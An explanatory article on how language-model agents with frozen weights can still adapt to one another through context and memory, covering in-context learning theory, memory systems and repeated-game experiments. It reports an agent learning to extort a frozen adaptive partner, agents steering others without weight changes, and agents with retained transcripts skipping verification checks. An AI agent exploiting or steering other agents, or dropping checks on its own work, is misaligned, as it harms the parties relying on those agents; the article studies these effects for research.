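# Co-adaptation among language-model agents with frozen weights

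## What frozen weights fix and what they leave free

Language-model agents co-adapt when each changes its behaviour in response to changes in the others' behaviour. These agents are programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they often work side by side. One agent may write code that another reviews, or competing shops may each use an agent to set prices. The models usually don't change while the agents work. Developers train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that training produced) and then run copies of it, often for months. Whether agents with frozen weights like these can adapt to one another depends on what the weights determine.

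### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. To set the weights, a training program compares the model's output with example text, or scores its attempts at a task, and shifts the weights slightly to make the better output more probable. Running the model does not change the weights. The software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats until the answer is complete. Since the draw usually involves chance, the same model can give different answers to the same question, but the probability of each answer stays the same while the weights are fixed.

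The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. It can include the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, documents, and messages from other programs. It has a maximum length, so a person or a program has to choose what goes in.

A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop with tools, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out, such as running code, searching files, setting a price or sending a message. The model outputs a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces its next output from the updated context. A frozen-weight agent is a language model with fixed weights in such a loop, with instructions, tools and usually some memory.

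Memory here means stored text. An agent's context normally disappears when a task ends, unless the software saves part of it. Private memory is text that one agent writes and only that agent later reads back into its context. Shared memory is any store that several agents can write to and read from, such as an ordinary project folder, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. A stateless agent keeps nothing and starts every task with the same context. A reset returns an agent with memory to its starting state by deleting what it has accumulated.

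Developers have practical reasons to leave the weights alone. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that updating them in a working system requires training infrastructure, risks overwriting old abilities, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks after every update. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes and revises its own library of skills, likewise says frozen models are common because continual updates are costly and complex.

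### A fixed rule and changing behaviour

A compact notation makes the central distinction visible. Write the agent's rule of conduct as

$$\pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{history})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the history is everything that has happened to the agent so far, and π (the "policy" in machine learning) gives the probability of each possible action after that history. Freezing fixes θ and therefore the policy, so the same history always yields the same probabilities. But every message, tool result and price adds to the history, and the policy may give different probabilities for the longer history. Strictly, only the part of the history that the software places in the context can affect the model, so the design of memory matters a great deal.

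A fixed rule can behave so differently with different partners that someone watching only its moves would take it for different players. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is a familiar example. In each round of the game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both score 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, and this rule never changes. Over ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates every time and scores 30 points. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates once, defects nine times and scores 9.

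A language model's rule is vastly more complicated, and it can respond to far more than the last move. How much its behaviour can shift with θ fixed has to be measured. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared two routes by which experience can affect later behaviour, the context and the weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, 109 tasks in four environments: repairing bugs in one codebase, operating a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. The stateless version succeeded 28.8% of the time. With frozen weights and a record of its earlier attempts in the context, the agent succeeded between 43.5% and 49.4% of the time, depending on which attempts the software kept. Updating the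 weights with GRPO, a training method that makes higher-scoring attempts more probable, raised the success rate to 37.0% without any such record. Using both raised it to 51.6%.

As its scores changed, the agent's behavior also changed greatly, even though θ stayed fixed. On the app tasks, the agent with retained experience soon almost stopped looking up documentation, and its attempts grew shorter. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running any exploratory queries, so it lost a chance to catch its own mistakes. These results do not show that context works better than training in general, because the model was small, each environment supplied only 21 to 44 tasks, and weight updates did slightly better than the best use of context on the database tasks.

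Tablan and colleagues found the same thing in simulated customer service for a bank. Their agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times and could write lessons to a memory that started empty. With Mistral Large as the model, telling the agent only whether each attempt had succeeded raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, whose rate stayed flat across the attempts. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after failed attempts, the ratio was 2.6. This larger ratio somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the later attempts repeated tasks whose solutions the agent had already received, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. There is less reason to doubt the flat rate of the agent without memory, which is what a frozen model produces when it starts each attempt with no history.

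A sceptic can reply that nothing in these experiments has adapted at all. The agent followed one unchanging rule throughout, and the rule happened to take its memory as an input. *Memento-Skills* has a formula that shows why this is partly a dispute about bookkeeping. In simpler notation:

$$P(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} p_\theta(a \mid s, c)\; r(c \mid s, M)$$

Here s is the current situation and M is the current memory. The software retrieves one stored item c with probability r, and the frozen model then chooses action a with probability p<sub>θ</sub>, given s and c. The agent's overall probability of taking the action is the sum of r × p<sub>θ</sub> over all the items. Even if the rules that determine r and p<sub>θ</sub> stay fixed, this overall probability can change when M changes. The agent therefore follows a constant rule if the memory counts as part of the situation, but an observer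 who looks only at the task can see it treat the same task differently at different times.

Both descriptions are correct, but they are not equally useful to someone who relies on the agent. A test with an empty memory checks the rule for only one memory state, so it doesn't guarantee what the same rule will produce after three months of other agents' messages.

### What counts as co-adaptation

The agents in the two experiments adapted to a code repository or a bank's procedures, but the repository and the procedures did not change in response. The experiments therefore don't show co-adaptation, which requires each side to adapt to the other.

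Biologists had to settle the same point about coevolution. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023) traces the strict modern definition to a short letter by the ecologist Daniel Janzen in 1980. Under that definition, one population changes a trait in response to a trait of another, and the second then changes in response to that change. Janzen was mainly concerned with what this excludes, above all species whose traits merely fit together. A milkweed's toxins may work well against the insects that specialise in eating it today, but the plant may have inherited them from an ancestor that faced different insects. Their present fit is therefore not evidence that the plant and the insects shaped each other.

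It is easy to make the same mistake about language-model agents, perhaps easier than with plants, because many of them run on copies of one model or on models trained on much the same text. If two such agents are separately asked to pick a meeting place in Paris, both may well name the Eiffel Tower, even though neither has responded to the other. The shared-training explanation is that agents behave alike because they learned the same things in training. Anyone claiming co-adaptation has to rule it out.

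One-sided adaptation is easier to mistake for co-adaptation, because one agent does change. When tit-for-tat plays a partner that always defects, for example, tit-for-tat adjusts, but the partner would have played the same moves against anyone. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) reviewed studies of people working with robots and other intelligent systems, and found that "co-" sometimes meant "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". For comparison, they also included papers that claimed co-adaptation but described only a machine adjusting to a person.

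Work on groups of language-model agents uses a similarly loose term. *ConMem* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "multi-agent adaptation" as the capability of agents to accumulate, retain and reuse experience from their interactions with other agents and with the environment. Frozen-weight agents in a group adapt in this sense, because the system changes only a passage of remembered advice at the start of the prompt and leaves the models, the agents' roles, the pattern of communication and the tools as they were. But the paper measures adaptation by success on tasks such as trivia questions and programming exercises, and a group could improve on those without any agent responding to a change in another.

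The strict definition of co-adaptation does not specify where the change has to be stored. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, a mathematical treatment of learning in groups, describes agents, which may be humans, animals or machines, that modify their behaviour according to the information they receive from one another. Its equations track how the probabilities of each agent's choices change over time. Those probabilities can change because θ changed or because the history did, and the definition covers both cases.

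### Why freezing looks like a remedy

The expectation that frozen weights would prevent co-adaptation comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in the same environment. A single learner's surroundings follow stable laws, so it can discover them, settle on the best strategy and keep it. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that most of what researchers know about single learners no longer holds once two or more agents learn at the same time, because each is trying to find the best response to others that keep changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

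Suppose two market stalls sell the same bread. The first charges 10, and the second learns by experiment that it earns the most by charging 9. The first then loses customers, learns from that and drops its price to 8, so what the second learned is now out of date. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) makes the general point that when one agent updates its policy, another agent's best action may change even in a situation that looks exactly the same to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's rewards can rise or fall even if its own policy never changes, because the other agents have updated theirs. When other agents are learning too, the mathematical guarantees that a single learner will eventually settle no longer apply.

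In this account, the trouble starts when an agent updates its parameters θ. If all updates stop, each agent faces partners whose rules are constant, so freezing the weights appears to remove the cause. A milder measure, timescale separation, has one agent change slowly enough that the others can settle before it moves. Freezing also appeals to anyone responsible for safety, because the model that runs is the same one that passed the tests.

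The argument is sound about rules, but it applies to behaviour only if an agent with a constant rule always behaves the same way, and an agent with a memory may not. Suppose two agents negotiate every week, and one of them keeps notes that the other cannot see. The same opening offer gets a friendly reply in the first week and a hard one in the tenth. To the agent that cannot see the notes, its partner's behaviour has changed, just as if someone had retrained it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues attribute non-stationarity to changes in the participants' behaviour, and their examples include robot football teams that switch between pre-defined behaviours depending on the state of the match. This switching requires no learning or parameter updates.

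Experiments can answer two remaining questions about a group of interacting agents whose weights θ are all fixed. The first is whether each agent's behaviour comes to depend on what the others did earlier. An experimenter can check this by altering one agent's early messages, rerunning the rest of the interaction many times, and looking for a shift in what the others do later, then repeating the test for each agent in turn. Many reruns are needed because tokens are drawn at random. The second question is whether this dependence leads the group to behaviour that no agent would reach alone. Answering it requires a comparison with the same agents working by themselves, or with a scripted partner whose moves ignore them.

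Two tit-for-tat players meet both conditions. If one defects by accident in the fourth round, its partner copies the defection in the fifth, while the first player copies the partner's previous move and cooperates. In the sixth they swap roles, and they keep alternating until the game ends, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Against a scripted partner who always cooperates, the effect of the same accident would be over in one round. Tit-for-tat is simple enough that we can work this out on paper. Nobody can do that with the weights of a language model, so we have to run agents built on one together to see how they interact.

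## How a model with fixed weights learns from its context

A language model with fixed weights can learn something new from a few lines of text. For example, if a prompt defines five made-up words, the model can often use them correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its context, with no change in its weights. They understand parts of the mechanism well. It starts with the model's later output depending on earlier text.

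### From earlier text to later output

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token in the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that revise them. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small neural network, which then processes each position separately. Earlier text can therefore affect later output only through attention.

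The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices (tables of numbers) to produce three new vectors, called its query, key and value. To update the current token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and gives a larger share to the closer matches. It then adds up the values in proportion to those shares. In slightly simplified form, the result is

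$$A(C,x) = x + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}$$

where C is the context, x is the current token's vector, q is its query, and k<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are the key and value of token i. The shares α<sub>i</sub> add up to one. A real model runs many of these calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is called an attention head.

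Training sets the matrices, but the keys and values also depend on the text. Suppose an agent's context contains a colleague's note that the warehouse code is 4471, and the agent later has to enter the code in a form. The query can then match the keys in the note, and the values carry 4471 to the answer. If the note had said 9020, the same matrices would have carried 9020 instead.

### Early accounts of in-context learning

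Catherine Olsson and colleagues described one such mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the context. If A was followed by B before, and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, explains that this takes two heads in different layers. Suppose each word is one token, and a story introduces a character named Zorvik Pell and later repeats "Zorvik". A head in an earlier layer has already added information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Pell" records that "Zorvik" came just before. At the second "Zorvik", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head copies "Pell" forward as a likely next word. This can work even if the name never occurred in the training data.

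Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by switching the heads off while models learned to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse. Switching off the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little or no difference. The test used simple sequences. The two-head account also leaves out the neural networks between the attention layers, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

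A model has to acquire induction heads during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified setting, the training time before such a head emerged grew with the square of the context length. The ability to learn from context is therefore stored in the weights, and freezing them preserves it.

A more ambitious theory holds that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on its context. The candidate is gradient descent, the standard method of training, which works out how each weight affects the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied contexts that contain pairs of numbers (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. Take a linear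 model y = Wx that starts with W = 0. After one step of gradient descent on N pairs, it predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An attention layer computes almost the same sum if its values are the y<sub>i</sub>, its keys are the x<sub>i</sub> and its query is the new x. The match is exact only if the layer uses the raw products of queries and keys and doesn't convert them into shares.

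For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3, and η is 0.4. One step of gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which gives a prediction of 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer makes the same prediction without changing any weights, by adding 2 × (1 × 3) and 4 × (2 × 3) and multiplying the total of 30 by 0.2.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that suitable weights exist, then trained single attention layers of this kind on many such problems and found that the learned weights matched their construction. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression (2023)* argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. The two accounts partly agree,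 because von Oswald and colleagues also found that models with several layers corrected for curvature. But both studied linear regression, and neither establishes what a large model does with a page of another agent's notes.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model learns anything new from its context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts the main evidence. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels of the examples in prompts with random ones reduced performance only a little. This suggests that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it already knows. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn from examples with switched labels. The answer affects how far an agent can move from what its training prepared it for, but even an agent that only selects among familiar behaviours can select a different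 one after reading a new message.

### A context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues did not try to identify the algorithm inside a transformer. They asked whether some change to the weights would have the same effect as a given context, and proved that one always exists under mild conditions. Their basic theorem concerns a single simplified block, in which an attention layer feeds a neural network that begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Write a for the attention layer's output without the context, and a<sub>C</sub> for its output with the context. Now change W by

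$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Here a<sup>⊤</sup> is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the changed matrix by a gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a)\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = W a_C$$

because a<sup>⊤</sup>a equals ‖a‖². The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers as it would have received with the context, and it produces the same output.

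A small case shows the arithmetic. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{so that} \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix gives Wa<sub>C</sub> = (2, 3) with the context, and the changed matrix gives the same result without it. The change ΔW has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Of all the changes that produce this match, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

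The theorem requires *a* to be non-zero and a matrix multiplication to come straight after the attention layer, but it places no conditions on how the attention layer works. Most real transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For a stack of such blocks, the equivalence requires a rank-one change in each block and a change to one of the block's bias vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that the network adds during its computation. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations differed by about a millionth.

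Many current models have no such bias vectors. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs of Gemma, Llama and several other model families. They also tested it on working models. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. A version of Gemma 3 with altered weights and no prompt produced the same forecast, token for token, as the original model with the prompt. This held with 32-bit numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable form of the calculation brought it back to 100%.

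These results don't show that a transformer edits its own weights. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. To find it, Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the original model on the full prompt and record the output of every block. They also had to recalculate the change for each new token, since it depends on the current token as well as the context. In general, no single change to the weights exactly reproduces a context's effect on every token the model might process next.

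The equivalence also doesn't explain why a context helps, because it holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues looked for separate evidence of useful learning in a small transformer trained on regression, by comparing the implicit weight changes with real training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions.

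Because of the equivalence, fixed weights restrict an agent's next output only slightly. After a month of messages, an agent may choose its next token exactly as a model with different weights and an empty context would. Unlike the effect of real training, this effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the context.

### What retained experience does to an agent

Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much such temporary effects add up to over a long series of tasks. In each of four environments, they ran the tasks in five random orders so that no result would depend on one lucky sequence. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each task, then 16 more that only supplied experience. The retained experience consisted of complete transcripts of earlier attempts, including the agent's actions, the environment's responses and the final result. The researchers tried four policies for choosing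 transcripts. The best one kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once the space was full.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained the agent with two methods, GRPO and SDPO. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, gives a copy of the model extra information, such as a successful attempt, and trains the agent to match the copy's predictions. Both methods adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for five of the combinations they tested. Where the agent retained experience, the rate is for the most successful of the four policies.

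| | Code repair | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless agent | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Retained experience only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Retained experience and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Retained experience more than tripled the success rate in the simulated laboratory but improved the database tasks by only about four points. Adding GRPO raised the mean by another 2.2 points, a small gain next to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and lowered the success rate on the app tasks. GRPO helped more consistently under a weaker policy, which kept the best attempt from each round even if it had failed. Under that policy, GRPO added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.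 With SDPO alone, the agent did slightly worse than the stateless one, mainly because of the app tasks. The comparison between GRPO and SDPO isn't quite even, because SDPO had more attempts to learn from and GRPO took more training steps.

Two runs show how the agent with retained transcripts skipped checks. In the first, the last database task was to sort loans by type of bank card and count them. The stateless agent tried a query before submitting an answer in all 16 attempts, while the agent with retained transcripts never did. In the second, an app task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the agent with retained transcripts requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of the correct $29.75 and submitted immediately. An agent with retained transcripts that was also trained with GRPO calculated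 the share correctly, read the requests back before submitting, and succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for the agent without GRPO.

Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent overextended a useful shortcut. It no longer needed to look up how an app worked, but it also stopped checking facts that were new in each task. GRPO may correct this because it rewards the outcome of the current task. They observed these patterns in the agent's records, but did not test the explanation by forcing the agent to make the checks or preventing it from making them.

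At the end of one task order, agents that had learned through both transcripts and weight training were tested with one or the other removed. On the code repairs, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with the trained weights alone and 23.6% with the transcripts alone. The agent had already met these tasks, so it may have remembered particular solutions. The test still shows a practical difference between the two routes, because a reset would have deleted the transcripts but left the trained weights in place. In an agent whose weights had never changed, a reset would have removed everything it had learned.

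The tasks did not adapt to the agent, but another player's moves would enter its context the same way as a test result or an error message.

### Memory beyond the context window

An agent can draw on a record of experience far longer than its context window (the maximum length of its context) if the software stores the record elsewhere and retrieves only the relevant part. *Memento-Skills* describes in detail a system that does this with a library of skills, each of which is a folder of instructions, prompts and program code. The system runs a cycle of reading, acting and writing for every task.

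In the reading stage, a program called a router selects the skill that seems most useful for the task and adds it to the model's context. If no skill suits the task, the system can create a new one. In the acting stage, the frozen model follows the skill through as many steps as it requires and produces an answer. A language model serving as a judge then compares the answer with the correct one.

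After each verdict, the system updates the skill's record of successes and failures. If the attempt failed, it also stores a general tip and calls a language model again to find the skill most responsible for the mistake. The system then rewrites that skill's files, for example by adding a warning or another approach. If the skill has already failed too often, the system designs a replacement. Before accepting a change, it generates a test case and restores the old version if the new one fails. Finally, it tries the task again.

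The model's output in one task thus becomes part of its input in a later one, and the effect can persist long after the original conversation has left the context window. *Memento-Skills* tested its system on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Letting the skills evolve raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA and more than doubled it on Humanity's Last Exam, a gain of 20.8 points. However, the judge had the correct answers while the system was learning. An agent in real use often has no such answers and could easily save a mistaken lesson as a success.

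*Memento-Skills* also cites a proof that a system of this type eventually settles on the best policy for choosing what to retrieve. The proof treats the memory's contents as part of the situation, much as the skeptic's account of a constant rule does, and assumes that the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. A code repository nearly meets that condition, but another agent with its own memory may not.

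### Limits of space and retrieval

Even a large context window fills up quickly. Mirtaheri and colleagues reserved about 76,000 tokens for transcripts, roughly the length of a short novel. The code-repair transcripts were so long that when the software deleted the oldest ones to make room, the agent reached its last task with experience from an average of 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks. When the software instead stopped adding transcripts once the space was full, it stopped after about four tasks, and the agent ended with experience from 3.2 of them. Both figures come from runs that also kept failed attempts. Even those few transcripts raised the success rate from 13.4% to 35.6%.

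When this space is full, the agent must either delete old transcripts or refuse new ones. When the agent also kept failed attempts, deleting the oldest transcripts gave a higher average success rate than refusing new ones in all four environments, but only by 0.6 to 4.3 points. When it kept only successes, the two policies differed by no more than half a point on the app and database tasks. An agent that deletes old transcripts can adapt when its surroundings change but may lose lessons it will need again, while an agent that keeps them also keeps lessons that are no longer true.

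Experience from one environment can also make an agent worse in another. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this by reusing an agent's transcripts in a different environment. Transcripts from each of the other three environments improved the agent's code repairs, but on the app tasks, transcripts from each of the other three made it worse.

An external library relieves the shortage of space, but the agent then has to find the right item in it. A common method is to retrieve the stored text that most resembles the request. This can retrieve the wrong item, since instructions for cancelling an order and for cancelling a subscription share most of their words but may require quite different actions. *Memento-Skills* therefore used artificial requests to train a router, a smaller model that chooses what the language model reads, to predict which skill would lead to success. The language model stayed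 frozen.

The system can also introduce mistakes when it writes skills. If it attributes a failure to the wrong skill, it rewrites correct instructions, and the generated test may not catch the error. Every later task that uses the skill then starts from the faulty version until another failure leads the system to repair it.

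## How adaptation between two frozen agents becomes mutual

When two frozen-weight agents work together, each one's output becomes part of what the other reads. Write h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> for their histories, including any stored memory, and a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> for their actions in round t. Then

$$a_1^t \sim \pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid h_1^t), \qquad h_1^{t+1} = U_1(h_1^t,\, a_1^t,\, a_2^t)$$

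$$a_2^t \sim \pi_{\theta_2}(\cdot \mid h_2^t), \qquad h_2^{t+1} = U_2(h_2^t,\, a_2^t,\, a_1^t)$$

Each agent draws its action from its fixed policy. The surrounding software U then adds both actions to each agent's history, and may shorten or summarise earlier entries. Only the two histories change, so the agents form a dynamical system in which a fixed rule and the current pair of histories determine the probabilities of the next pair.

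The adaptation is mutual because each agent's action appears in the other's equation. Agent 1's action in round 1 enters agent 2's history and can change what agent 2 does in round 2. Agent 2's action then enters agent 1's history and can change what agent 1 does in round 3. By then agent 1 is responding partly to the consequences of its own behaviour. The loop breaks if the software leaves the partner's actions out of either agent's history, or if either agent's policy gives the same probabilities whatever the partner did.

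### Two agents and two names

Suppose two agents write parts of the same program and need a common name for some quantity, either "total" or "sum". They can't discuss it, but after each round, each agent's context shows which name the other used. Each agent picks a name at random in the first round, keeps it after a match, and switches to the other name with probability s after a mismatch.

A mismatch ends only if exactly one agent switches. If neither does, they still disagree, and if both do, they have merely swapped names. The probability that a mismatch ends in a given round is therefore 2s(1−s). Half of all pairs disagree in the first round, so the probability of disagreement after n further rounds is

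$$D_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - 2s(1-s)\bigr)^n$$

With s = 0.5, the probability of disagreement halves every round, falling from 1/2 to 1/64 after five more rounds. With s = 0.97, a mismatch has a less than 6% chance of ending in any round and lasts about 17 rounds on average, because both agents usually switch at once, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Agents that rarely switch, with s = 0.03, take the same average time to agree.

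Under the same rule, agreement stays at 1/2 if the software wipes both memories after every round, because every round is then a first round. It also stays at 1/2 if the software wipes only one agent's memory, because the other agent then has to match a coin toss.

Testing one agent alone is a poor guide to how a pair will behave. Against a partner that always writes "total", the agent with s = 0.97 ends a mismatch after 1.03 rounds on average, while the agent with s = 0.5 needs two. The first agent looks like the better coordinator in this test, but it needs 17 rounds when paired with a copy of itself. A language model's chance of switching can depend on everything in its context, so an experimenter has to measure it with the partners it will work with.

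### Extortion and cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied a coupled system whose agents had learned their rules by training. The agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, and compressed the history of a game into 128 numbers. They played a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and its partner lost 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

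Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against a wide range of simple opponents. Five probabilities defined each opponent: its chance of cooperating in the first round and its chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the play which opponent it faced. Once trained, it found the best response to a particular opponent within a single game, with no change in its weights. The researchers call this in-context best response.

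They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In a simple version, the extorter answers each cooperation with cooperation 70% of the time and each defection with defection. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, a gain of 0.4. Defecting brings no such return, so a partner that adapts to earn more will learn to cooperate every time. The extorter gains an average of 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 points each time its partner cooperates.

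The frozen agent lost out because it adapted. An agent that always defected could not have been led into cooperating on bad terms. The new agent averaged about 0.9 points under one training method. Under another, against a frozen agent trained by the same method, it averaged about 1.25, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Freezing the first agent also made it easier to exploit, because its rule stayed the same for as long as the opponent needed to train against it. A company that runs one unchanging model for months gives its competitors the same opportunity, although this experiment doesn't show that a large language model is equally easy to extort.

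Finally, Weis and colleagues let two extorting agents play each other. Within a game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation while both sets of weights were fixed. Training between games strengthened this tendency. With the second training method, though, some pairs moved towards cooperation at first but later fell back into mutual defection.

When the researchers combined all this in one training run, in which agents played half their games against simple opponents and half against other learners, the agents learned to cooperate reliably. Training ended in mutual defection when agents didn't need to learn about an opponent from its play, either because they received a description of it at the start or because they trained only against another learner.

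Training produced the agents' ability to infer an opponent's strategy, their extortion, and their lasting cooperation. With fixed weights, the agents found a best response, gave in to an extorter, and moved towards cooperation with another extorter over at most 100 rounds. Each new game began with an empty history, so the experiment can't show how far two permanently frozen agents with lasting memories would adapt to each other.

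### The fast loop and the slow loop

Weis and colleagues' agents adapted at two speeds, in context during each game and through their weights between games. Mathematicians have a standard treatment of systems like this. In the version in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), two players continually adjust their strategies x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> to reduce their own costs f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>:

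$$\dot{x}_1 = -\tau\, Df_1(x_1, x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -D_2 f_2(x_1, x_2)$$

The dots denote rates of change, and the D terms give the direction in which each player's cost rises fastest. A small τ makes player 1 slow. As the ratio of player 1's speed to player 2's approaches zero, player 2 can treat player 1 as standing still, and player 1 can treat player 2 as having already settled. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) uses the same timescale separation to analyse the slow process as if the fast one had always adjusted to it.

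Language-model agents can adapt to each other slowly, through changes to their weights, or quickly, through changes to their histories. In the slow loop, one developer retrains a model on data that other agents have influenced, and the other agents' developers respond by retraining theirs. Freezing the weights removes this loop but leaves the fast one unchanged.

The usual guarantees also assume that the fast process settles when the slow one stops changing. Two agents that read each other's output every round are both fast, and freezing their weights doesn't make one slower than the other. In the two-name example, the fast process can settle on either "total" or "sum", but with s = 0.97 it takes a long time to reach either. Having one agent keep its name for ten rounds before reconsidering could create a difference in speed within the fast loop. With s = 0.97, its partner would nearly always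 match that name in the next round.

In earlier research on agents that influence one another's learning, both agents learned by updating their weights. According to Weis and colleagues, such methods, including the one in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), need a "naive" learner that updates its parameters often and a second learner that updates slowly and steers it. In their own experiments, in-context learning replaced the naive learner's parameter updates, so other agents can steer an agent even when its weights are frozen.

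### How well language models adapt in repeated games

Language models can only co-adapt to the extent that each one responds usefully, or at least consistently, to the other's play. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured this with regret, the difference between what an agent's choices cost it and what the best single action would have cost if it had taken that action every time:

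$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

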